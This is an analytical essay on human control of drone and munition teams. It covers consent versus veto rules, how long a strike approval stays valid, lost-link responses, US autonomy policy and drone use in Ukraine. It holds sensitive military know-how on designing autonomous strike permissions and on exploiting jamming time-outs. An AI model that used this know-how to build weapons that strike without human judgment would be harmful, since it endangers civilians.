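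*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war in Iraq, killing three people. The system was operating under management by exception, and its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training in a very complex system.

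Cummings, Bruni and colleagues call this an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. The operators may well have trusted the system too much, but a careful operator who had 15 seconds and a display that was wrong might also have failed to object. The case is therefore at least as much a warning about vetoes that people can't really use.

### Experiments with four drones

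Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulation where one person supervised up to four aircraft. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that consent gave the best performance, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust. They also cite a 2004 follow-up study in favor of consent, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that the follow-up found no difference.

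In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version, and completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself when the mission's rules allowed, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each step. The version that Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to consent predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them, such as moving the deadline for a target.

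In the busier session, operators with these recommendations scored significantly lower than the other operators. They kept trying to prevent possible conflicts in the future schedule and neglected what was happening at the time. Scores for the other three versions, including manual control and exception, did not differ significantly from one another.

This is weak evidence against consent because the two versions automated different tasks. One made suggestions about the schedule, and the other fired weapons. A system that needed approval to fire but made no suggestions about the schedule might have done much better.

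Operators destroyed eight targets that commanders had cancelled in a chat window, seven of them in the busier session. Operators with the veto made more of these errors than those in the two middle groups, although they had scored highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias. But operators under manual control also made more of these errors than the middle groups, and they had no automated firing to rely on. Some of them may have missed the chat message. With so few people and errors, the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

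*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules in a larger experiment, on a task without weapons. The analysis covered 41 people, who each flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers, the team labeled them as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person then chose a safe route for a convoy. The software missed 2 of 26 targets and, except under manual control, mislabeled 2 of the 24 it found. It was therefore about 92 percent reliable both at finding targets and at labeling them, close to the 95 percent in the 2002 study.

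Each person worked under four arrangements. Under manual control, the person chose every label. With advice, the software suggested a label, but the person had to select it. With consent, the software selected the label and the person confirmed or changed it. With the veto, the software entered the label at once and the person could change it later. The veto arrangement corresponds to level 7 on the scale because the person had no time to object before the software acted.

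| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first three rows, consent and the veto were both significantly better than manual control and advice, but did not differ significantly from each other. The result for advice is surprising because advice gave people the same information as consent. Apparently, having the label already selected saved enough time to make a difference.

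People corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels and found fewer of the targets it had missed with the veto than with consent. The veto probably made up for this by counting correct labels without anyone having to confirm them. If the score covered all 26 targets, the software's labels alone would have scored about 85 percent, so people made up for only about one of its four errors per mission, on balance, under either rule.

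Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent offers the best balance, but only their evidence on catching errors favors it, not their evidence on overall accuracy. They excluded six people whose trust in the drones was unusually high or low. This may have removed some of the people most likely to accept the software's labels without checking, so the experiment may understate the problem in both arrangements.

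### How many drones one person can supervise under each rule

Because management by exception doesn't need an answer to every proposal, it should let one person supervise more drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many, using what appear to be the same 12 people and sessions. They added waiting time to the fan-out formula:

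fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time here includes the time a drone waits while the operator helps another drone, and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each drone in the earlier fan-out example also waited a minute for the operator to notice its problem, the fan-out would fall from 41 to about 14.

In the experiment, unnoticed problems caused the most delay, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 percent under management by exception and by as much as 67 percent under other versions of the software. Automatic firing spared operators some routine work, but they still had to notice when a drone was flying into a threat area or its plan was out of date.

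Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also compared operator capacity across earlier studies. They found that operators could handle four or five vehicles when they had some automated help with navigation and the machine needed their consent for mission decisions. The next large increase, to between 8 and 12 vehicles, came only when designers introduced management by exception for navigation or mission decisions. Some of the studies behind this conclusion are listed below, and in all of them an autopilot kept the vehicles in stable flight.

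| Most vehicles per person | Rule for navigation | Rule for mission decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | Manual | Consent |
| 4 drones (Ruff and colleagues) | Consent to exception | Consent |
| 5 armed drones | Consent | A choice of options, or consent |
| 8 munitions | Fully automatic | Consent to exception |
| 11 aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable |
| 12 cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Consent |

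These figures don't show that management by exception for mission decisions raises capacity. The person with 12 missiles had to approve mission decisions, as did the person with only two drones. How much navigation the machine did alone seems to matter more. The missiles and munitions also flew one way, which left little time for anyone to intervene. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues themselves assigned the levels after the studies were over, and they warn that most of the studies used expert observation rather than a common performance measure to judge whether control was acceptable.

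### Arguments for consent and for exception

The main argument for consent is accountability, because each action has a person who approved it. A wrong proposal is carried out only if that person also makes a mistake. Some participants in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment also disliked learning about decisions afterwards, and one would "rather confirm first before the drone does."

However, an operator can approve an action without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. In every descent, either an instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so didn't stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to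 miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

These were trained pilots with one aircraft each, so an operator with 20 drones is unlikely to do better. Consent also doesn't prevent automation bias. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe tests of a system for armed drones in which operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the team destroyed more objects that were not targets. If an operator approves everything, consent makes him responsible for the machine's errors without giving him real control over them.

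Supporters of management by exception say it is faster and reduces operators' workload. A drone can act even when every operator is busy, which matters if the opportunity lasts only seconds. But management by exception can be slower than management by consent when an operator responds quickly. In the truck example, a drone under consent can leave after 5 seconds if the operator approves by then, while a drone under exception waits the full 20 seconds unless the designer also lets the operator approve early.

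The saving in workload is uncertain for a similar reason. If 90 of 100 proposals are right, consent requires 90 approvals, while exception requires only 10 vetoes. But the operator doesn't know which 10 are wrong, so he still has to check all 100. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarize a series of US Air Force simulations. In the first, people took longer to plan routes with high automation than with low, because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. In a later one, people with high automation became complacent and missed a faulty route after a run of correct ones.

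This complacency can change which rule is better. Suppose the team loses 60 points each time it follows the wrong truck. If the operator checks 60 percent of the proposals under either rule, the team loses 240 points under exception and 360 under consent. But if he comes to trust the software and checks only 20 percent under exception, the drones take 8 wrong actions instead of 4, and the loss rises to 480. A designer who measures how often operators check under consent therefore can't assume they will check as often under exception.

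Rebensky and colleagues suggest displaying the software's confidence in each label so people know which to review. This could save work if the confidence is accurate, but it won't help people find wrong labels that have high confidence.

### Setting the default by stakes and reversibility

A team doesn't have to use the same rule for every action. Cummings and Mitchell think management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, where an error does great harm, but more appropriate for reconnaissance. The choice of rule can also depend on whether the operator can undo the action.

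In the truck example, suppose the operator usually sees within a minute that the drone is following the wrong truck and calls it back. The wrong action then loses perhaps 5 points instead of 30, and exception does better as long as the software is right more than a third of the time. But dropping the team's only spare radio relay on a hill can't be undone. If a wrong drop loses 200 points and missing a correct one loses 10, exception does better only if the software is right more than 95 percent of the time.

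The designer can also split an action into two steps. The drone could fly to the hill unless the operator objects, then wait for approval before releasing the relay. By the time the drone arrives, the operator may have had several minutes to look at the map.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible results. A drone with 30 seconds of battery left should land at the best place it can find if nobody answers, because otherwise it will crash. Management by exception can work well even when the stakes are very high, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a critical state. High stakes are a reason to require consent only if acting wrongly would be worse than wrongly failing to act. For a strike, the mission's rules may require a person's approval regardless of which error is worse.

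The disadvantage of mixed rules is that the operator has to remember what happens if he doesn't answer a request. In two of the simulations that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people first assigned tasks to drones and then planned the routes. They performed better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun think that people with mixed levels sometimes acted as if the wrong level was in effect. An operator with 80 drones could make the same mistake and ignore a request, thinking the drone would wait for him. Setting one rule for each type of action before the mission would probably help, as would showing on every request what will happen when the time runs out.

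If each operator could choose the rule for dropping the radio relay, what happened after 20 seconds of silence might depend on who was on shift. In another of the Air Force simulations, people could change the level of automation for analyzing images at any time. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose the one that required their consent.

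## Requests for permission to strike in munition teams

Much of the research on large drone teams concerned the low-cost autonomous attack system (LOCAAS), a weapon that Sycara and Scerri (2009) describe in *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams*. It had a small turbojet engine with fuel for up to 30 minutes, and a laser radar with software that identified possible targets. The first version needed nobody's permission after launch. It flew a preprogrammed search pattern by itself until it found a target or ran out of fuel.

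Later projects joined such weapons into teams. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh worked on teams that a few operators could control. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*, the project's Air Force sponsors imagined hundreds or even thousands of these munitions flying to support troops. The simulation with 200 munitions by Scerri and colleagues is evidence that a team of that size can coordinate without a central computer, but it doesn't show how well people would handle the team's requests to strike.

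The decision to launch a single LOCAAS leads to at most one strike. One decision to launch 200 munitions in the same way could lead to 200 strikes on targets that no person had seen. A team of munitions can avoid this by requesting permission to strike during the flight.

### From detection to authorization

As in the earlier plan to attack a truck, the team identifies a target, such as a missile launcher, pairs it with a munition that can reach it, and requests an operator's authorization to attack. The authorization should have an expiry time, after which the munition has to request it again.

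The operator needs different evidence for different parts of his decision. A close picture helps him recognize the launcher but may cut out the house next to it. To judge the danger to civilians, he needs a wider picture and needs to know when the munition took it.

Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, tested part of this process with twelve men aged 20 to 45 from a US Air Force base. Each man controlled 4, 8 and 16 simulated munitions. They sat at a laptop with a map and used a mouse to designate targets and assign weapons. A poster beside the laptop showed pictures of possible targets.

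In the manual mode, the operator authorized each pair of weapon and target separately, and the munition flew straight to its target. In the cooperative mode, a program coordinated the attack so that all the munitions would hit at nearly the same time. The munitions attacked only after the operator had authorized every pair, and some then took longer routes to avoid arriving early. Each man completed nine trials of each combination of mode and team size, after three practice trials of each.

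| Munitions and mode | High-priority targets hit | Time to plan | Time from authorization to last hit | Spread of hit times (standard deviation) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, manual | 3.3 | 39 | 63 | 10.2 | 29 |
| 4, cooperative | 3.3 | 22 | 117 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 8, manual | 6.6 | 61 | 66 | 17.6 | 39 |
| 8, cooperative | 6.7 | 36 | 125 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 16, manual | 12.5 | 105 | 75 | 27.4 | 51 |
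| 16, cooperative | 12.3 | 70 | 148 | 9.1 | 21 |

(The paper doesn't give the unit of time, but it is probably seconds.)

The men hit about as many targets in either mode, but the cooperative mode reduced their workload and the time they spent planning. It also brought the hits closer together in time, which matters if the enemy can move or take cover after the first one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the men rated their ability to attack with 16 munitions at once at 3.8 in the cooperative mode and 1.5 in the manual mode.

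The 648 trials produced only two false alarms, more likely because the targets were easy to recognize than because people are good at stopping wrong strikes. To test how well operators prevent wrong strikes, researchers would have to include many objects that look like targets but aren't.

The cooperative mode also lengthened the time between each authorization and the hit. If the times are in seconds, an operator with 16 munitions took 70 seconds to select and authorize his targets, and the last hit came 148 seconds later, more than three and a half minutes after his first selection. A truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour would cover 1.8 kilometers in that time. Carretta and colleagues describe no rule for when an authorization expires.

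### How a correct answer becomes wrong

Even if a munition keeps a moving truck in view, the truck may drive from an empty road into a village after the operator approves the strike. The operator may have identified the truck correctly, but the strike could now be wrong because of the people nearby. The same can happen with a parked truck if people gather around it.

Suppose that in each minute there is a 2 percent chance of a change that would have made the operator refuse. If the rate of such changes is c per minute and the designer accepts a risk α that the approval is out of date, it should expire after

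T = −ln(1 − α) / c.

For a risk of 5 percent, an approval would last about 2.6 minutes. The cooperative attack with 16 munitions would take longer, so the operator would have to look at the first targets again before the munitions hit. In a busy town, where the rate might be 10 percent a minute, the approval would expire after about 30 seconds.

The rate is hard to estimate, and it can rise suddenly when a school day ends. An operator could therefore also attach conditions to his approval, for instance that the truck is still outside the village. This works only for changes that the munition can detect. It may be able to check the truck's position against a map, but not whether the men beside the truck are soldiers or mechanics.

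Fuel also limits how long a munition can wait for permission. Suppose a munition with 30 minutes of fuel finds a target after 22 minutes and needs 3 minutes to reach it. The operator then has 5 minutes to answer. In the earlier queue, where each drone needs a 30-second answer every 20 minutes, fewer than 1 percent of answers would take longer than 5 minutes with 20 drones, but 37 percent would with 36 drones.

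A munition low on fuel also gives up less by striking a doubtful target. Most drones can fly home, but the original LOCAAS was lost whether or not it found anything. Suppose a doubtful target is worth 3 points on average. With ten minutes of fuel left, the chance of finding something better might be worth 4 points, so the munition should keep searching. With one minute left, that chance is worth almost nothing, and a program that only maximized points would request a strike. As fuel ran low, the operator would receive worse proposals and have less time to check them. Designers can prevent this by requiring the same standard of evidence however much fuel is left.

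Several munitions may also report the same target. They measure its position with some error, so one truck can appear on the map as two. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 meters in each direction, two reports of one truck will be more than 50 meters apart 21 percent of the time. A program that merged only reports within 50 meters would send the operator many duplicate requests. Merging all reports within 80 meters would leave fewer than 2 percent of duplicate pairs separate, but it would often combine two trucks parked 60 meters apart.

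Duplicate requests could also undo a refusal. One operator may recognize an ambulance and cancel the attack, while another with a worse picture approves it. A refusal should therefore apply to the object and reach every munition that might report it again.

It is less clear what an approval should cover. If it covers only one munition striking one target, as in the manual mode, the team has to send a new request when that munition runs short of fuel. If it covers the target, another munition can take over without a new request. This saves the operator time, but the replacement might approach from another direction and endanger different people.

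### What a permission covers

So far, each permission has been for a target the operator has seen. He could also permit strikes on a class of targets, such as one model of missile launcher, or set an area and a period in which the munitions may attack that class.

| Permission | Example | What the operator leaves to the software |
|---|---|---|
| One target | This launcher | Carrying out the strike |
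| A particular group | The six tanks in this column | Which munition hits which tank, and when |
| A class | Any launcher of this model | Finding and choosing the targets |
| A class within an area and period | Any launcher of this model in this valley before noon | Finding and choosing the targets within those limits |

When the operator permits strikes on a class of target, the share of strikes that are mistaken depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose a valley contains 10 launchers and 200 civilian trucks, and the munitions examine each vehicle once. The software recognizes 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of trucks for launchers. It then selects 9 launchers and 2 trucks on average, so 18 percent of its targets are wrong. If the valley contains only 2 launchers, the same software selects 1.8 launchers and 2 trucks on average, so more than half of its targets are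 wrong.

The period matters for the same reason. If 50 more trucks drive into the valley every hour, each hour adds half a wrong target on average. An operator who sets the area and period therefore controls much of the risk, but only if he knows what traffic to expect.

### Directive 3000.09

The US military's main policy on such permissions is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced the original 2012 text. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level or require a person to approve each strike.

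The directive puts weapons into two categories according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Under these definitions, a munition permitted to strike one particular launcher is semi-autonomous, and one permitted to strike any launcher of the same model is autonomous.

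A weapon that attacks unless its operator objects, as under management by exception, is still autonomous, although the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A "fire and forget" homing missile can be semi-autonomous if the operator selected its target and the launch procedures make it unlikely that the missile will find another. The original LOCAAS would count as autonomous because it searched for its own targets.

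Three senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against equipment such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review.

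For both categories, the directive's closest equivalent to an expiry time is a rule that a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. For example, a munition chasing a truck might have to request permission again when the truck leaves the approved area. The directive doesn't specify these limits in minutes or kilometers.

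The U.S. Department of Defense changed its rule on lost communications in 2023. When the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft failed or degraded, the older text explicitly allowed the weapon to attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. The 2023 version does not state this restriction. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

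For a semi-autonomous munition, the practical difference may be small. A munition that began to choose its own targets after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous, and a weapon designed to do so would normally need the senior review. But the older rule covered this case directly, whereas a designer now has to infer the answer from a definition. Neither text prevents a munition from finishing an attack on a target that an operator selected before the link failed, if the attack stays within the other limits.

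The 2023 version may no longer be in force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities.

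In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision of the policy could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also suggested that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident to turn a host country against US bases. Congress has considered writing parts of the policy into law. A defense bill would require human judgment and reports of incidents with autonomous weapons, but the bill doesn't spell out what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

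Another Pentagon document, the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, points toward wider permissions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that the military's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The two statements are compatible because the official described present practice and the chapter concerns the future.

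### Must a person approve each attack?

States have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. When its members met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument.

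A group of government experts now has two years to do so and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

Proposals for binding rules on autonomous weapons don't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would prohibit those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition and Amnesty International joined in calling for a mix of prohibitions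 and controls. Under such proposals, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles might remain legal within limits, but a person would have to select every human target. It is less clear how the proposals would apply to a munition that recognizes a truck by its shape and kills the driver.

*Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) comes closer to demanding a human decision for each attack. Visser, who works for the Australian Defence Force, argues that a person should remain the ultimate decision-maker, partly because only people can bear responsibility for deciding to use force. Some companies have also set limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon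 then took coercive measures against it.

One argument for individual approval is that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or where and when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes this point and adds that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Whether harm is disproportionate depends on who is nearby, and someone who approved a whole class of targets hours earlier may not have known who would be there.

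The main arguments for wider permission are speed and unreliable radio links. If a munition needs an answer within 20 seconds or can't reach its operator, a rule requiring approval for each strike prevents it from striking. Supporters of the rule can accept losing these strikes in order to keep control, but an armed force may be unwilling to do so if it expects its enemy to have no such rule.

The experiment with 16 munitions partly supports both sides. It shows that one person can authorize 16 strikes in under two minutes, at least when the targets are easy to recognize. But the operators had an average of only 4 to 7 seconds per munition to select the target, assign the weapon and authorize the attack. Nobody could properly weigh the danger to civilians in that time, and the experiment didn't ask the operators to do so. A rule requiring approval of each attack would therefore also have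 to limit how many requests an operator receives, because otherwise the operator could comply by quickly clicking through them.

Even a careful approval can come too early. In one of Visser's imagined missions, two pilots with poor communications judge the risk to civilians, decide to attack, and release long-range missiles. The pilots then turn back while the missiles adjust their own course and aim. Their approval doesn't protect someone who arrives at the target during the flight, unless the missiles can still receive an order to stop.

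## When the operator cannot be reached

An order to stop works only if it arrives, and a drone can lose its link to jamming, terrain, distance or a simple fault. The drone often can't detect the failure directly. It notices only that no answer has come, which can have four causes:

- The operator is busy and hasn't opened the request.
- He has opened it but hasn't decided.
- The request never reached him.
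- He answered, but the answer never reached the drone.

When a drone gets no answer, the right response depends on the cause. If the operator is busy, the drone might try someone else. If he is still deciding, a second message would only interrupt him. If the request or the answer was lost, the drone should ask again. If it was the answer that was lost, the operator's proxy can resend it without interrupting him.

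Two kinds of automatic message help the drone tell these cases apart. The operator's proxy can send one receipt when a request arrives and another when the operator opens it. The drone and the ground station can also exchange a short link signal every second.

| What the drone receives | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Link signals and a receipt for arrival | The operator is busy |
| Link signals and a receipt for opening | He hasn't decided |
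| Link signals but no receipt | The request or the receipt went missing |
| A receipt, then no link signals | Unknown: he may have answered since |
| Neither | The link has failed, perhaps before the request arrived |

A message confirming receipt can also be lost. Confirming the confirmation doesn't solve this, because whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. The drone and the operator therefore can't both be certain that they agree. They can still number each request, so that a repeated approval doesn't send a second munition to the same target.

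The link signals have to show that the link works in both directions. Aviation rules distinguish the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries its status back, and UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures* explains that losing either counts as a lost link. If only the downlink fails, the drone still receives signals from the ground, but none of its requests arrive. The drone can detect this if each signal from the ground includes the number of the last signal the ground received from it.

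The designer also has to choose how many missed signals in a row count as a lost link. Suppose one signal in five goes missing at random. If a drone declares a lost link after five misses, it will raise a false alarm about once an hour, and a team of 80 will raise more than one a minute. If it waits for ten misses, the whole team will raise a false alarm about every 42 hours, and each drone will take only five seconds longer to notice a real failure.

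Waiting longer for an answer helps when the operator is busy but not when the link is jammed. If the operator takes 2 minutes on average to answer, extending the time-out from 5 minutes to 10 raises the chance of an answer from 92 percent to 99. If an enemy jams the link for half an hour, the chance is zero either way, and the longer wait uses more battery. An enemy who knows the time-out can also jam the link for that long to remove the operator from the decision, if the drone then acts on its own, or to end the mission, if it flies home. Under management by exception, the time to object should therefore start only when the drone has confirmation that its message arrived.

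### Seven responses to a lost link

| Response | What to settle before launch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Where the drone may wait, and for how long | The jamming outlasts the battery |
| Return | The route, the landing place and the battery level for turning back | Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, or the drone leads an enemy to its crew |
| Continue an approved task | Which tasks, and the time and area in which approval holds | The situation changes and nobody can stop the drone |
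| Relay through a teammate | Which drones may leave their work to carry messages | The relay loses its link too, or its own work goes undone |
| Store the request | How long the request and its answer stay valid | The answer arrives too late |
| Pass authority to another operator | The order of succession, and when the first operator's rights end | Both operators give orders, or neither has a link |
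| Abort | Where to land, and how to make a weapon safe | A brief interruption ends the mission |

A drone can try several of these in turn if it has time for all of them. Suppose the group at the bridge loses its link while it waits for a decision. Its drones have 25 minutes of battery, need 8 to fly home and keep 5 in reserve, so they can wait for 12. The link last worked 6 kilometers back, toward home. A drone flying at 20 meters per second can carry the request there in 5 minutes, wait 2 for an answer and return in another 5, which uses all 12 minutes. If the group first holds for a minute in case the link recovers, the answer comes too late. Stored requests suit slow decisions like this one, but not a decision about a truck that will disappear in 20 seconds.

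A lost link can also become a worse emergency if the drone drifts or flies out of its area. *Fly Away*, CAP Drone Wiki's checklist for drone crews, recommends programming a geofence before the flight if the drone has one. A geofence is a boundary that limits how far the drone can go.

### Civil lost-link procedures

Civil aviation relies mainly on making the aircraft predictable. Under the FAA notice *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), some unmanned aircraft that lose their link automatically fly a pre-programmed route and send air traffic control the transponder code 7400. Other aircraft still sent 7600, the code for radio failure, so the notice instructed controllers to treat that code as a possible lost link too.

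The FAA later moved the procedure into its standing order for controllers. A copy of that text, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, says that the crew's lost-link procedure is part of the flight plan and is stored in the aircraft's flight management system. A controller who sees the code looks up the procedure in the aircraft's certificate or waiver, then coordinates with others so that the aircraft can carry it out. The FAA treats crewed aircraft with failed radios much the same way, since controllers work from what they expect the pilot to do.

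Other countries have been slower to adopt the code. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) reported that an international panel had agreed on 7400. The United Kingdom scheduled its adoption for May 7, 2026, but according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, the code was still not a global standard. A newer document, DO-400, gives procedures for civilian aircraft whose link fails for too long, but according to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA would have to consider it formally before it became official guidance.

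Military operators can copy the civil practice of deciding before launch how a drone team will respond to a lost link, and telling everyone affected. But they may not want the team to announce the lost link by radio, and a known route home makes the team easy to ambush. The civil procedures also cover only where the aircraft flies, not what happens to a request it sent just before the link failed.

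### Flying on under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, many attack drones that lose their link continue a task that a person has already approved. The simplest version is common on FPV drones, which are small drones that a pilot flies by live video. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps steering toward it if jamming cuts the connection.

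There is good evidence that soldiers use this function. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone holds its target after the signal drops. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometers away, which he thought impossible without the additional guidance. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said in August 2026 that many drones now had the function. He said it helps even without jamming, because a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. These accounts show that the function works in some attacks, but not how often.

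Sources disagree about how widespread the technology is, partly because they count different things. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) did not count drones as fully AI-enabled if they could follow a target but not tell targets apart by themselves. The newsletter Trench Art counts drones that only steer themselves to the target, and dates their large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

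Drone makers and governments make stronger claims. The Fourth Law says its software takes over in the last 500 meters and greatly improves the success rate, according to a company release reported in Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. Another maker claims that its drones killed soldiers in a test without a person choosing the target. The team inferred this after piloted drones found "a couple" of bodies in the area, according to AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*, a summary of a New Scientist report.

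Ukrainian officials have made a similar claim about a Russian drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. The software suggests the drone could recognize objects, but the computer and software alone can't show whether an operator had already selected the target.

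The risk of flying on depends on how long ago someone approved the target. A drone flying at 25 meters per second covers the last 500 meters in 20 seconds. If, as in the earlier example, there is a 2 percent chance per minute of a change that would have made the operator refuse, an approval given at the start of those 20 seconds is out of date by the strike in less than 1 percent of attacks. An approval given 30 minutes before the strike is out of date in 45 percent.

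Some drones may soon search for targets as well as finish attacks. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it searches for the target by itself. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometer flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. According to a Ukrainian adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026), Russia's long-range Geran drones can also navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, which would make satellite jamming less effective.

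A bad default action can make jamming dangerous for the people it is meant to protect. A Ukrainian presidential adviser claims that Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*). If the adviser is right, the drones' default action is to attack a place that nobody chose.

Links can also fail without jamming. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) reports that some Ukrainian strike drones use satellite internet, so their crews can fly them from anywhere in the country. In October 2026, a disruption of one such service, the Pentagon-funded Starshield, stopped the video from drones already on their way to targets. A commander put the losses at over $1 million, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield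 Disruption*. A teammate that depends on the same service can't relay a drone's request to the operator during such a disruption.

### MoRoCo: planning the next contact

Robots can assume that they will be out of contact most of the time and arrange each contact in advance, rather than react when a link is lost. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for teams that explore caves and buildings with short-range radios. Each team has one operator and a few robots.

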